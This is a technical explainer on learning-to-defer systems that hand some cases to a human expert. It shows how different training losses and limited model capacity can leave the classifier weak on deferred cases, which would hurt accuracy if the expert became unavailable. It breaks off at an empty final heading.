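# Lost standalone accuracy in classifiers trained to defer to a particular expert

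## How deferral training works and what standalone accuracy means

Learning to defer trains a machine-learning system to either answer a case itself or hand it to a person. Researchers have proposed it for medical diagnosis, content moderation, fraud detection and bail decisions, where a model can handle many of the cases but a professional is still better at some. The system trains on past cases that record both the correct answer and the person's answer, so it can adapt to that person's strengths. But the model may never learn to answer the cases that person takes, and nobody notices while the person is still there to take them.

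*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) motivates the method with a hospital that screens chest X-rays for pneumonia. The *classifier* predicts from each X-ray whether the patient has pneumonia. The *rejector* decides whether to use that prediction or have a radiologist read the X-ray instead. The radiologist is the *reviewer* (most papers say "expert"). X-rays left to the classifier are *kept* cases, those sent to the radiologist are *deferred* cases, and *coverage* is the share of X-rays that are kept.

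Each training example contains an image, a true label and the reviewer's answer. The label and the reviewer's answer are separate even when both come from doctors. Mozannar and colleagues suggest using the consensus of three or more radiologists as the label, and the reading of a single radiologist who had no part in that consensus as the reviewer's answer. The reviewer may also know things the image does not show, such as the patient's history.

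### The system loss

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, wrote down the quantity that such a system should minimize. It is a count of errors, and its name is the 0-1 system loss, because each case costs 0 if the final answer is right and 1 if it is wrong:

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here x is the X-ray, y its true label and m the radiologist's answer. The classifier h predicts h(x), and the rejector r keeps the case when r(x) = 0 and defers it when r(x) = 1. The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all the X-rays the hospital might see, with their labels and the radiologist's answers. *System accuracy* is 1 − L. Some versions add a penalty for the reviewer's time, but the usual starting point is the form without it. *Learning to Defer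 under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) also starts there.

When an X-ray is deferred, r(x) = 1, so the factor 1{r(x) = 0} is zero. That factor multiplies the only term containing h(x), so the X-ray contributes only the radiologist's error to L, whatever the classifier would have answered. Reversing every answer that a finished system's classifier would give on deferred cases would not change L.

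*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) describes a common design in which one model chooses among the labels plus an extra option, "defer". When the model defers, the classifier is "left unspecified", so the paper sets its output to label 1. This is harmless as a notational convention, but a diagnostic tool that followed it would give the same diagnosis for every X-ray meant for the radiologist. A real network still computes a score for each label on deferred cases, and the quality of those scores depends on the loss that training minimizes.

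A good system can still contain a good classifier. Mozannar and Sontag also worked out the best possible pair when the classifier h and the rejector r can be any functions. The best classifier picks the most probable label for every x, as an ordinary classifier should, and the best rejector defers when the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as that label. Mou and colleagues extend the result to a radiologist whose reliability changes over a shift, and find that only the rejector has to change as her reliability does.

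So at the theoretical optimum, a hospital can have both the best system and the best classifier. But another classifier that agrees with this one on kept cases and guesses on the rest has exactly the same 0-1 loss, L. Real training also has finite data, a network of limited size and a smooth substitute for the error count (a *surrogate loss*), so it is uncertain which of the two classifiers a given project will produce.

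### Standalone accuracy

*Standalone accuracy* is the accuracy of the classifier on all cases with deferral switched off. Write c for coverage, k for the classifier's accuracy on kept cases, d for its accuracy on deferred cases and e for the reviewer's accuracy on deferred cases. Then:

system accuracy = c·k + (1 − c)·e

standalone accuracy = c·k + (1 − c)·d

The two formulas differ only in the last letter, and system accuracy does not depend on d. In an invented example, the rejector keeps 600 of 1,000 X-rays and defers 400, most of which show support devices such as tubes or pacemakers. The classifier is right on 570 of the kept X-rays and the radiologist on 360 of the deferred ones, so system accuracy is 93%. The hospital's dashboard shows 93% however well the classifier would have done on the deferred X-rays. The classifier's standalone accuracy is 91% if it would have been right on 340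 of them, but 77% if it would have been right on only 200, no better than a coin flip.

Published results can also leave standalone accuracy unknown. In one experiment, Mozannar and Sontag used small photographs in ten classes with a simulated human annotator. Their best method kept 51.67% of the test images, classified 99.2% of those correctly, and reached a system accuracy of 96.29%. These figures put c·k at about 51% but place no limit on d, so standalone accuracy could be anything from 51% to over 99%. It was probably far above 51%, because a plain network scored 90.47% on the same kind of images in another of their experiments. The 99.2% is accuracy on kept cases only, though it is easy to mistake for the classifier's accuracy on all cases.

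A fair measure of the damage compares the classifier trained to defer with a *plain classifier*, meaning one of the same architecture trained on the same labels with no reviewer in the objective. The *standalone gap* is the plain classifier's standalone accuracy minus that of the classifier trained to defer. If the plain classifier scores 91%, the gap is zero in the first version of the hospital and 14 points in the second. Subtracting standalone accuracy from system accuracy overstates the damage because it includes the reviewer's contribution. In the first version, accuracy falls from 93% to 91% without the radiologist, but there may be nothing wrong with the classifier. The radiologist contributed those two points, perhaps from records that no image model could have used.

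Researchers often plot accuracy as they move the rejector's threshold from deferring everything to deferring nothing. Standalone accuracy is the value at the "defer nothing" end of the curve. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) labels the 0% deferral end of its curves as the base model's accuracy and the 100% end as the expert's.

Mozannar and Sontag plotted such curves for a large collection of chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist who was always right on images with support devices and right 70% of the time on the others. They report that the scores of the system trained to defer separated sick from healthy patients better than those of two baselines over the entire range of coverage. If that holds at full coverage, their classifier was no worse alone than a plain one. This may be because it was trained normally for three passes through the data before a single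 pass with the deferral loss. Training with a reviewer does not seem to produce a standalone gap automatically.

### Why researchers wanted the classifier to adapt

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced learning to defer as a fix for rejection learning, an older method in which a model may decline to answer and receives a fixed penalty each time. A fixed penalty implies that the reviewer who takes the case next is equally good at everything. Their counterexample is a melanoma detector that does badly on non-pigmented melanomas. Under rejection learning, it passes those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient would be better off with the model's unreliable answer. They replaced the fixed penalty with the reviewer's actual loss on each case, and showed that learning to defer reduces to rejection learning when that loss is constant.

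In general, they advised training and evaluating the whole pipeline that a model is part of, "rather than solely focusing on the model itself". They wanted to improve fairness as well as accuracy, since a model can defer less often for groups the reviewer is biased against.

Madras and colleagues used records of criminal defendants to simulate a decision-maker who had extra information but made erratic decisions about younger people, which they simulated by flipping those decisions with 30% probability. The flips made the decision-maker less accurate overall than the model, but the best deferring systems still beat both the decision-maker and an ordinary classifier.

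Later work went further and changed the classifier itself. Charusaie and colleagues aim to learn predictors that improve on the human's weaknesses, rather than ones optimized for average error. Mozannar and Sontag expected the largest gains where data or model capacity is limited. This approach is sensible enough in the hospital, because effort spent on images the radiologist already reads well is wasted as long as she keeps reading them.

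There are two broad ways to build such a system, and the survey *AI, Meet Human* (2024) gives their usual names. *Joint training* fits the classifier and rejector together on one objective that includes the reviewer's answers, so the classifier can adapt to the reviewer. *Staged training* fits the classifier first, without the reviewer, and then fits a rejector to work with it.

Madras and colleagues treat the decision-maker as a fixed black box, but they suggest, citing research on common patterns in human decisions, that a model trained on one decision-maker could generalize to others. They also mention a way of blocking part of the training signal so that the classifier remains a good predictor by itself. Neither remark is central to the paper, which is about how well the classifier and decision-maker perform together.

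### What exposes the weakness

In the simplest case, the radiologist leaves and nobody takes over, so the classifier has to classify every X-ray itself. The system's accuracy then equals the classifier's standalone accuracy, which is 91% or 77% in the hypothetical hospital, until someone retrains the classifier or hires a successor.

An expert's temporary absence causes the same fall in accuracy for a shorter time, but the practical choices are different. Some deferred X-rays can wait until Monday, and retraining makes little sense if the radiologist will be back before it finishes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) raises this worry about fraud analysts.

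A weaker replacement is harder to spot, because the system keeps running as designed. The rejector, fitted to the old radiologist, sends the same 400 X-rays to the new one, who is right on 300 of them instead of 360. System accuracy drops to 87% whichever classifier the hospital has. If it has the classifier that would be right on 340 of those X-rays, engineers can refit the rejector to send them to the classifier instead, which brings accuracy back to 91%. If it has the one that would be right on 200, deferring to the weaker radiologist is still better, and accuracy stays at 87% until the hospital retrains the classifier. System accuracy depends on how well the new radiologist does on the deferred cases, so one with an equally good overall record but different strengths could lower it just as much.

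The "replacement" may be the same person some hours later. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy cases that readers correctly clear, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Expert availability changes commonly enough that some newer methods plan for it. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) allows experts to leave, return or join without refitting the ones already there. This keeps the routing up to date, but it does not help a classifier that has not learned the cases the system may now need to route back to it.

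### Specialization and underfitting

A standalone gap can arise in two ways, and the literature uses the terms for them inconsistently. *Specialization* means that the classifier does better on kept cases at the expense of deferred ones. *Underfitting* means that it fails to learn what its architecture and data would allow, on both kept and deferred cases. Mozannar and colleagues discuss specialization under the heading "Underfitting The Target", where they warn that a classifier built to complement the human may have high error on the points it defers. Leitão and colleagues call the same problem specialization and say that it makes the classifier "useless in the instances likely to be deferred". They argue this from how the training works and offer no experiment for it.

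Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) use "underfitting" in a different sense in *When More Experts Hurt*. They trained an image classifier alongside a growing set of simulated specialists in dog breeds. As the number of specialists grew, the accuracy of both the classifier and the whole system fell, even though the system could always ignore the added specialists.

The invented hospital gives a numerical example of the two. In every row, the same rejector keeps 600 X-rays and defers 400, and the same first radiologist reads 360 correctly.

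| Classifier | Right on kept | Right on deferred | Standalone accuracy | Standalone gap | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 560 | 350 | 91% | none | 92% |
| Specialized | 570 | 200 | 77% | 14 points | 93% |
| Underfitted | 520 | 300 | 82% | 9 points | 88% |

A team that picks its model by system accuracy would reject the underfitted classifier and choose the specialized one, which has the largest gap of the three. Underfitting lowers system accuracy, although a strong reviewer and a rejector that defers more often can hide much of the drop. Specialization doesn't lower system accuracy and may even raise it. Telling the two problems apart requires comparing the model with a plain classifier, separately on kept and deferred cases, using the same split for both models. A real system can have both problems at once, in which case the gap on kept cases gives some idea of how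 much is due to underfitting.

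## How the training objective decides what the classifier learns on deferred cases

The system loss L does not depend on the classifier's answers to deferred X-rays, but developers train neural networks on a smooth surrogate loss instead of L itself. L counts errors, and a tiny change to the network's weights usually leaves the count unchanged, so L gives gradient descent no direction. Several surrogates are designed to minimize the same L, but classifiers trained on them learn very different amounts about the deferred cases. The surrogates differ most on examples that the reviewer got right, where either keeping the case or deferring it could have led to a correct answer.

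Most of these surrogates use a network with one score per label, g_1 to g_K, and one more score, g_defer, for handing the case over. A *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_i = exp(g_i) / [exp(g_1) + … + exp(g_K) + exp(g_defer)]

Using exp(g_defer) as the numerator gives p_defer. The system defers when g_defer is at least as high as every label score. With deferral switched off, the classifier picks the label with the highest score, so standalone accuracy depends only on how the label scores rank. A plain classifier has no g_defer and minimizes the *cross-entropy*, −log p_y, where y is the true label. The cross-entropy is small when p_y is high and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero.

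### The mixture loss

Madras and colleagues borrowed their objective from mixtures of experts, an older design in which a gate divides the cases among several trainable predictors. In their version one of the "experts" is a person, so training can change only the classifier and the gate. For one example, the loss is

L_mix = (1 − π) · (classifier's loss) + π · (reviewer's loss)

where π is the probability that the rejector defers. At test time the system defers when π is above 0.5. Mozannar and Sontag wrote a version for any number of labels. Its classifier's loss is the cross-entropy, with a softmax over the labels only, and its reviewer's loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

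The factor (1 − π) scales how much the classifier learns from each example. At π = 0.9, an X-ray counts a tenth as much as it would in ordinary training, and at π = 0.99, a hundredth as much. The factor depends on the rejector's estimate for that kind of X-ray, not on whether the radiologist read this particular one correctly. This could be self-reinforcing, because the classifier learns little about the cases the rejector already defers and stays weak on them, so deferring them continues to look right.

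With unlimited data and capacity, a small but nonzero factor would do no harm, because it multiplies the loss for every label equally and the classifier would still learn the right probabilities for that X-ray. But L_mix is linear in π, so its minimum is normally at π = 0 or π = 1, and at π = 1 the classifier's term disappears.

The point at which π switches from 0 to 1 is also wrong, because the multi-label version compares the classifier's cross-entropy with the reviewer's error rate, and the two are on different scales. For an X-ray with a 90% chance of pneumonia, the best possible classifier would be wrong 10% of the time, but its average cross-entropy would be 0.33. A radiologist who is wrong on 20% of such X-rays has a loss of 0.20, so minimizing L_mix sends her the X-ray even though the classifier is more accurate. Mozannar and Sontag proved that this loss is not *consistent*, meaning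 that minimizing it over all possible functions does not always minimize the system error.

In their experiments the loss failed in the opposite direction. They trained a network on photographs in ten classes, with a simulated reviewer who was perfect on the first *k* classes and guessed on the rest. For *k* up to 7, the trained system almost never deferred. They explain that the network eventually fitted its training images perfectly, so its loss fell to zero while the reviewer's did not change. The system scored 90.40%, against 90.47% for a plain network. Because it classified nearly every image itself, its standalone accuracy was about the same, and the standalone gap was negligible. For *k* = 8 and 9, the best systems appeared about halfway through training. Their classifiers scored about 86% on all validation images and just over 89% on the images they did not defer. Stopping training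 early may explain some or all of the shortfall from 90.47%.

It is not clear that this experiment tested the factor (1 − π). The rejector of Madras and colleagues takes the classifier's output as an input, so training the rejector would normally change the classifier too. The blocked signal mentioned earlier is the one from π back into the classifier. Blocking it leaves (1 − π) in their formula, so deferred cases still count for less. Mozannar and Sontag instead describe a classifier that trains on the cross-entropy alongside the rejector and cannot adapt to the reviewer. A classifier trained that way should have no standalone gap, while one trained on the formula might have a large one. Anyone reusing an implementation should check whether the deferral probability multiplies the classifier's loss.

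### The softmax surrogate L_CE

Mozannar and Sontag proposed their own surrogate, which treats deferral as an extra class and adds a second cross-entropy term for it:

L_CE = −log p_y − 1{m = y} · log p_defer

The first term, which pulls probability towards the true label, applies at full weight to every X-ray in the training set. The second term pulls probability towards deferral, but only when the reviewer is right, and the two then compete because probabilities sum to 1. When the reviewer is wrong, the network trains on the true label as usual.

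To see where the competition ends, fix an X-ray x. Let η_i be the probability that its true label is i, and P(M = Y | x) the probability that the reviewer is right about it, or *a* for short. Averaged over the possible labels and reviewer's answers, the loss is

−Σ η_i log p_i − a · log p_defer

The weights on the logarithms add up to 1 + a. Differentiating with respect to the score g_i gives (1 + a)·p_i − η_i, and setting this to zero gives

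p_i = η_i / (1 + P(M = Y | x))

The same step for g_defer gives p_defer = a / (1 + a). If an X-ray has a 70% chance of showing pneumonia and the radiologist reads such images correctly 90% of the time, the minimizer puts 0.37 on pneumonia, 0.16 on no pneumonia and 0.47 on deferring. The system therefore defers, which is the right decision because the radiologist is correct 90% of the time and the classifier's best guess, pneumonia, would be correct 70% of the time.

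The reviewer's skill enters the label probabilities only through 1 + a, which divides them all equally, so it can't change their order. With deferral off, the classifier answers "pneumonia", and rescaling 0.37 and 0.16 to sum to 1 recovers the original 70% and 30%. So at the minimum, the classifier is the one that unlimited plain training would have produced, and the standalone gap is zero however good the reviewer is and however much the system defers. Mozannar and Sontag's consistency theorem also implies this, since it shows that both the classifier and the rejector match the best possible ones at every x.

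The argument assumes unlimited data because it uses the true averages at each x. It also assumes unlimited capacity, because it sets the scores for one X-ray without changing those for any other, which a network of limited size can't always do. Adding reviewers or a penalty for deferral also changes how well real networks learn from this loss.

Mozannar and colleagues later criticized L_CE because it penalizes the network for not fitting the true label even when it defers. The criticism is fair if only system accuracy matters, but the penalty is useful to a hospital that might lose its radiologist, because it trains the classifier on the cases it defers.

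### Reweighting with alpha

Mozannar and Sontag also gave L_CE a dial. A parameter α multiplies the label term on examples where the reviewer is right, and leaves everything else alone:

L_CE^α = −(α · 1{m = y} + 1{m ≠ y}) · log p_y − 1{m = y} · log p_defer

At α = 1, this loss is L_CE. Below 1, it puts less weight on fitting the label in cases the reviewer already gets right. At α = 0, the network learns labels only from cases the reviewer gets wrong. The loss is no longer consistent when α differs from 1, and the same derivation as before shows the effect on the classifier.

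Let a_i be the reviewer's accuracy on X-rays like x when the true label is i. Label i occurs with probability η_i. In a share a_i of those occurrences the reviewer is right and the label term has weight α, and in the rest it has weight 1. The total weight on log p_i is therefore

η_i · [α·a_i + (1 − a_i)] = η_i · [1 − (1 − α)·a_i]

At the minimum of the training objective, the label probabilities are proportional to these weights. If the reviewer is equally accurate on every label, the bracket is the same for all labels and their order doesn't change, unless every weight is zero. Otherwise, the classifier lowers the probabilities of the labels that the reviewer is more accurate on.

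The following example is an illustration and does not come from any of the papers. A kind of shadow on an X-ray means pneumonia 60% of the time and something harmless the other 40%. The radiologist calls nearly all such shadows pneumonia, so she is right on 95% of those that are pneumonia but only 20% of the harmless ones. The example uses α = 0.5.

| | Pneumonia | Harmless | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
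| True probability, η | 0.60 | 0.40 | |
| Reviewer's accuracy, a_i | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.65 overall |
| Weight at α = 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Weight at α = 0.5 | 0.315 | 0.36 | 0.65 |

The system correctly defers at either setting, because the radiologist is right 65% of the time and the best guess only 60%. But at α = 0.5 the classifier's own answer has changed to "harmless". If the radiologist leaves, the tool will clear patients who more likely than not have pneumonia, and its accuracy on these X-rays will be 40% instead of 60%. More data would not fix this, because the wrong answer is part of the exact minimum of the loss. In this example the answer flips once α drops below about 0.59.

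Values of α above 1 can cause the reverse error by giving too much weight to the labels the reviewer knows well. With the same radiologist and α = 2, a case with a 40% probability of pneumonia and a 60% probability of being harmless would get weights of 0.78 for pneumonia and 0.72 for harmless, so the classifier would predict pneumonia.

A flip like this requires an ambiguous image and a reviewer whose accuracy differs between labels. When the label is clear from the image, one η_i is close to 1 and any α above zero ranks the labels correctly. So α below 1 probably matters less for clear photographs than for borderline diagnoses, although with finite data it still reduces how much the classifier learns from cases the reviewer gets right.

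The usual way of choosing α does not protect the classifier's accuracy. Mozannar and Sontag recommend trying values between 0 and 10 and keeping the one with the best system performance on validation data. In their experiments with ten classes of photographs, α = 0.5 gave higher system accuracy than α = 1 for every reviewer from k = 1 to k = 9, by up to 1.3 points. A team following the advice would therefore have chosen 0.5 over 1, even though the classifier was less accurate on kept cases at 0.5. When Mozannar and colleagues later used L_CE as a baseline, they also tuned α, trying 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. A result published under the name L_CE may therefore come from a version without the guarantee on the classifier.

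### The realizable surrogate L_RS

Mozannar and colleagues wanted a loss under which the classifier could leave more of the work to the reviewer. They started from the probability that the whole system is right, which is the probability of keeping the case and classifying it correctly plus the probability of deferring to a reviewer who is correct. In terms of the softmax, this is p_y + p_defer when the reviewer is right and p_y when she is wrong. Their loss is −2 times its logarithm:

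L_RS = −2 log(p_y + 1{m = y} · p_defer)

The factor of 2 makes the loss an upper bound on the number of system errors. The mixture loss also combines the classifier's and reviewer's performance, but it adds two separate losses, whereas L_RS adds the probabilities and then takes one logarithm.

When the reviewer is wrong, L_RS is twice the ordinary cross-entropy. When she is right, L_RS depends only on the sum p_y + p_defer. A network that puts 0.90 on deferring and 0.05 on the true label therefore has the same loss, 0.10, as one that puts 0.05 on deferring and 0.90 on the true label. In the paper's words, "there is no penalty for choosing to do one or the other". Under L_CE, the network would have to keep a substantial probability on the true label whether the reviewer is right or wrong.

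### One X-ray under each objective

Another illustrative calculation, for a single training step, shows the difference in size. Suppose the radiologist has read an X-ray correctly, and the network assigns a probability of 0.90 to deferring, 0.05 to the true label and 0.05 to the other label. (With more than two labels, the last figure is the total for all the incorrect labels.) For the mixture loss, let π = 0.90 and let the classifier's own softmax give 0.5 to each label, which is 0.05 and 0.05 rescaled to sum to 1.

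The gradient on a score is the rate at which the loss changes as that score rises. Training moves scores against their gradients, so a negative gradient raises the score. For the true label's score, the gradients are:

- L_CE: −1 + 2·p_y = −1 + 0.10 = −0.90
- L_RS: −2·[p_y / (p_y + p_defer) − p_y] = −2·(0.0526 − 0.05) ≈ −0.005
- L_mix: −(1 − π)·(1 − 0.5) = −0.1 · 0.5 = −0.05

L_CE pulls the true label up about 170 times as hard as L_RS and 18 times as hard as the mixture loss. Under L_RS, nearly all the upward pull goes to deferral, whose gradient is about −0.095. The pulls on the true label and on deferral are proportional to their current probabilities, so whichever is ahead gets further ahead.

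These figures exaggerate one contrast. The classifier's answer depends on the gap between the true label's score and the other label's score, and training also lowers the other label's score. The table adds the two effects and shows what would have happened on the same X-ray if the radiologist had been wrong.

| Objective | True label, reviewer right | Other label, reviewer right | Total push apart, reviewer right | True label, reviewer wrong |
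|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_CE | −0.90 | +0.10 | 1.00 | −0.95 |
| L_CE^α, α = 0.5 | −0.425 | +0.075 | 0.50 | −0.95 |
| L_CE^α, α = 0 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 | −0.95 |
| L_mix | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| L_RS | −0.005 | +0.10 | 0.105 | −1.90 |

L_RS and the mixture loss produce almost the same total push here, each about a tenth of L_CE's. At α = 0, the step pushes both labels down equally, so the classifier learns nothing from the example about which one is correct.

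The last column shows where L_RS and the mixture loss differ. When the rejector expects the radiologist to be right and she is wrong, the mixture loss still gives the X-ray only a tenth of its full weight, but L_RS gives it full weight. A classifier trained with L_RS therefore keeps learning in the deferred region as long as the radiologist makes mistakes there. If she is right on nine in ten such X-rays, the one she gets wrong provides almost all of the training signal for the true label's score. But her mistakes are not a representative sample of the cases, because they include too few of the kinds she is good at. Setting α = 0 introduces the same bias deliberately.

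These are gradients on scores at one moment, and they don't predict how many percentage points of standalone accuracy the classifier loses. A network may also classify deferred cases well because they resemble kept ones. The gradients do show how much direct training signal each loss provides on a case once the rejector is confident about deferring it, and L_RS and the mixture loss provide little.

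### Why realizable consistency favors ignoring deferred cases

L_RS is named for *realizable consistency*. Ordinary consistency concerns minimizing over all possible functions, but in practice people search a particular class of models, such as linear ones. A surrogate is realizable-consistent if minimizing it within the class is certain to find a classifier and a rejector that together make no system errors, whenever the class contains such a pair. Mozannar and colleagues proved this for L_RS, provided that multiplying all of a model's scores by a constant gives another model in the class. Linear models and common neural networks satisfy this condition.

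The proof works because multiplying an error-free pair's scores by a very large number brings L_RS close to zero on every case. On kept cases p_y approaches 1, and on deferred cases p_defer approaches 1 and the reviewer is right. No pair can do better, and any pair that makes errors does worse.

With L_CE, by contrast, p_y and p_defer can't both be near 1 on a case the reviewer gets right. The smallest possible loss on such a case is 2 log 2, or about 1.39, with half the probability on each. If an error-free system defers with near certainty and leaves the true label with a probability of 0.001, its loss on that case is 6.9. A different pair that makes a few system errors but fits the labels better can have a lower total loss, and minimizing L_CE will then select that pair. Mozannar and colleagues proved that L_CE is not realizable-consistent. In a simulation with linear models, where an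 error-free pair existed but no linear classifier could fit all the labels, their method reached 97.9% system accuracy and L_CE reached 89.1%.

Realizable consistency can lower the classifier's standalone accuracy. Suppose the only error-free pair in a model class has a classifier that is wrong on every deferred case. Minimizing a realizable-consistent loss must yield that pair, so a loss that rules it out to keep the classifier accurate on deferred cases is not realizable-consistent. If the class also contains an error-free pair whose classifier is right everywhere, minimizing the loss can yield either pair, and nothing in the loss favors the one with the more accurate classifier.

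Mozannar and Sontag showed that the mixture loss is also realizable-consistent, which fits with its classifier term vanishing on deferred cases. Mozannar and colleagues add a cross-entropy term to L_RS so that the classifier fits all cases, but the combined loss is no longer realizable-consistent.

### Losses with both kinds of consistency

For a while it looked as though a developer had to choose. L_CE was consistent but not realizable-consistent, and Mozannar and colleagues could not determine whether L_RS was consistent in the ordinary sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, settled the question with a family of losses that have both properties. ("Bayes-consistent" is their term for ordinary consistency.)

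They began by rewriting the system loss. Let f be the system's choice among the labels and "defer". On one example, the count of errors equals

1{m ≠ y} · 1{f ≠ y} + 1{m = y} · 1{f ≠ y and f ≠ defer}

Only the true label is acceptable when the reviewer is wrong, but deferring is equally acceptable when she is right. Replacing each count with a decreasing function Ψ of the matching probability gives a loss of Ψ(p_y) when the reviewer is wrong and Ψ(p_y + p_defer) when she is right. Choosing Ψ(t) = −log t gives L_RS apart from the factor of 2, so L_RS is consistent after all. Other choices are Ψ(t) = 1 − t and a set of functions between the two, with a parameter q that runs from 0 (the logarithm) to 1.

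The theorem of Mao, Mohri and Zhong is about the system's choice f. Once "defer" has the highest score, f is "defer" whatever the order of the labels below it. The theorem therefore doesn't constrain that order, so it doesn't show that these losses match L_CE in leaving no standalone gap given unlimited data and capacity.

The earlier X-ray shows that the order can be wrong. Use the same probabilities (60% pneumonia, 40% harmless) and the same radiologist (95% and 20% accurate). Averaged over labels and answers, L_RS is

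−2·[0.57 log(p_1 + p_defer) + 0.03 log p_1 + 0.08 log(p_2 + p_defer) + 0.32 log p_2]

where label 1 is pneumonia. Setting the derivatives to zero gives p_1 ≈ 0.27, p_2 ≈ 0.36 and p_defer ≈ 0.37. The system defers, as the theorem promises. With deferral off, the classifier answers "harmless", the less likely label. Most of the true pneumonias count towards p_1 + p_defer, where deferral can satisfy the loss, while most of the harmless shadows count towards p_2 alone. L_CE at α = 1 would have kept the labels in the right order, so two losses can both be consistent for the system and still produce different classifiers.

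With Ψ(t) = 1 − t, the classifier learns even less. The average loss is 1 − 0.6·p_1 − 0.4·p_2 − 0.65·p_defer, which is lowest when all the probability is on deferring. Both labels' probabilities end at zero, and the loss does not determine which label ranks higher. The classifier also learns less and less from the reviewer's mistakes. On the X-ray in the table above, a mistake gives the true label's score a gradient of about −0.05 under this loss, compared with −1.90 under L_RS, and the gradient shrinks further as the label's probability falls.

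Mao, Mohri and Zhong tested the family on hate speech, predictions of reoffending and photographs labelled by people. They report system accuracy, accuracy on kept cases and coverage, but not standalone accuracy. On the photographs, the classifier trained with q = 0.7 kept 76.8% of cases and the one trained with L_CE kept 64.3%. Both were over 98% accurate on the cases they kept, but either could be the more accurate one if it had to classify every case.

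Their results give some idea of how much system accuracy a cautious developer would lose by using L_CE. The best of the new losses scored 0.5 to 0.6 points higher than L_CE on each of the three datasets, which is about as much as repeated runs vary. L_RS scored 0.4 points higher than L_CE on the photographs and 0.2 higher on hate speech, but 0.3 lower on reoffending. On data like these, L_CE with α fixed at 1 seems the better choice for a hospital that can't count on keeping its reviewer, at least among objectives that train the classifier and rejector together without an added term.

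## How limited model capacity forces a choice between cases

A classifier with unlimited capacity could give its best answer to every X-ray. In a real classifier, all the cases share a limited number of parameters, so a change that corrects some answers can make others worse. Plain training resolves these conflicts by minimizing the overall loss, while joint training tends to favor the cases the classifier keeps. Since the rejector defers where the reviewer is strong, the classifier tends to get worse on the cases she reads best.

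### One line for two groups

Mozannar and Sontag illustrate the problem with a linear classifier and a linear rejector, each of which can divide the cases only with a single straight boundary. The data contain a majority group and a minority group. A straight line separates the two labels well in the minority group but not in the majority group. Part of the majority group needs a complicated curve, and in another part only the expert can tell the labels apart, using information the classifier does not have. The expert labels the whole majority group correctly.

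A line fitted to all the data will probably not separate the classes well in either group, but another line can separate the two groups from each other. The best system uses that second line as its rejector, sends the majority group to the expert and fits the classifier to the minority group alone.

Suppose the reviewer is always right on group R, which makes up 60% of cases, and guesses between two labels on group B, which makes up the other 40%. The best linear classifier for all the data gets 75% of each group right, while one fitted to B gets all of B and 50% of R right. With either classifier, the best rejector defers R and keeps B. Fitting the classifier to B therefore raises the combined accuracy of classifier and reviewer from 90% to 100%, but lowers the classifier's standalone accuracy from 75% to 70%.

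| Training | Classifier on R | Classifier on B | System accuracy | Standalone accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | 75% | 75% | 90% | 75% |
| Joint | 50% | 100% | 100% | 70% |

The staged classifier is also the plain classifier, so joint training leaves a standalone gap of 5 points. This average combines a loss of 25 points on R with a gain on B that partly offsets it. If the reviewer leaves, accuracy on R drops from 100% to 50%, compared with 75% under staged training. The loss can matter even while she is there. Leitão and colleagues point out that a specialized classifier can't usefully advise a human on deferred cases, and in this example its second opinion on R would be right only half the time.

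Joint training is 10 points more accurate than staged training while the reviewer is present and 5 points less accurate while she is absent, so its average accuracy is higher unless she is away more than two-thirds of the time. A hospital that cares more about accuracy in its worst month than about average accuracy may still prefer staged training.

The gap depends on how large R is. If R were 80% of cases, the line fitted to B would have a standalone accuracy of 60%, at least 15 points below the plain classifier. If R were 40%, the line fitted to B would get 80% of all cases right, which beats the 75% compromise. Unless some other line did better still, plain training would choose it too, and there would be no gap. So there is more reason to suspect a gap when a low-capacity classifier defers most of its cases.

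### How deferred cases hold the classifier back

*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021), which uses "triage" to mean deferral, gives a general condition under which a plain classifier is not the best one to pair with a human. At the plain classifier's optimum, the gradient of the loss over all cases is zero, so the gradients from the cases it would defer and the cases it would keep cancel out. If these two gradients are not each zero, the deferred cases are holding the parameters away from values that would suit the kept cases better. Okati and colleagues prove that some other classifier then gives a better combined system.

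Because of the same cancellation, a small step in the direction that helps the kept cases most lowers their total loss by almost exactly as much as it raises the total loss on deferred cases. The standalone loss therefore hardly changes at first, but it rises faster as the classifier moves further from the plain optimum. This suggests that mild specialization may reduce standalone accuracy only slightly and strong specialization much more, although the argument is about a smooth loss and not about accuracy. A flexible enough model can bring the gradient to zero on the kept and deferred cases separately, and then fitting the deferred cases no longer limits how well it fits the kept ones.

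In their first experiment, Okati and colleagues used a model with a single parameter. It had to predict a curve that was steep on two intervals and shallow on two others, and the parameter could set only one steepness. Simulated people made noisy predictions of the same curve. The mean squared errors were:

| Model | Deferral rule | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | None | 0.0053 |
| Trained alone | Best for this model | 0.0020 |
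| Trained for deferral | Best for this model | 0.0009 |
| Trained for deferral | Best for the model trained alone | 0.0031 |

The model trained for deferral predicted some regions very accurately but, in the paper's words, "gives up" on others. In the last row of the table, the people were the same and only the rule for choosing their cases had changed, yet the specialized model did worse than the ordinary one under the same rule. This matters for deployment because a hospital could cause the same problem by adjusting its rejector, even if the radiologist stays the same.

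They saw the same pattern with deep networks on hate-speech tweets and galaxy images. As training went on, the loss fell on kept cases and stayed high on deferred ones. Limited capacity alone can't explain these results, because the algorithm leaves deferred cases out of each training step. Even a network large enough to fit every case would have received little training on the deferred ones.

### The theoretical gap between joint and staged training

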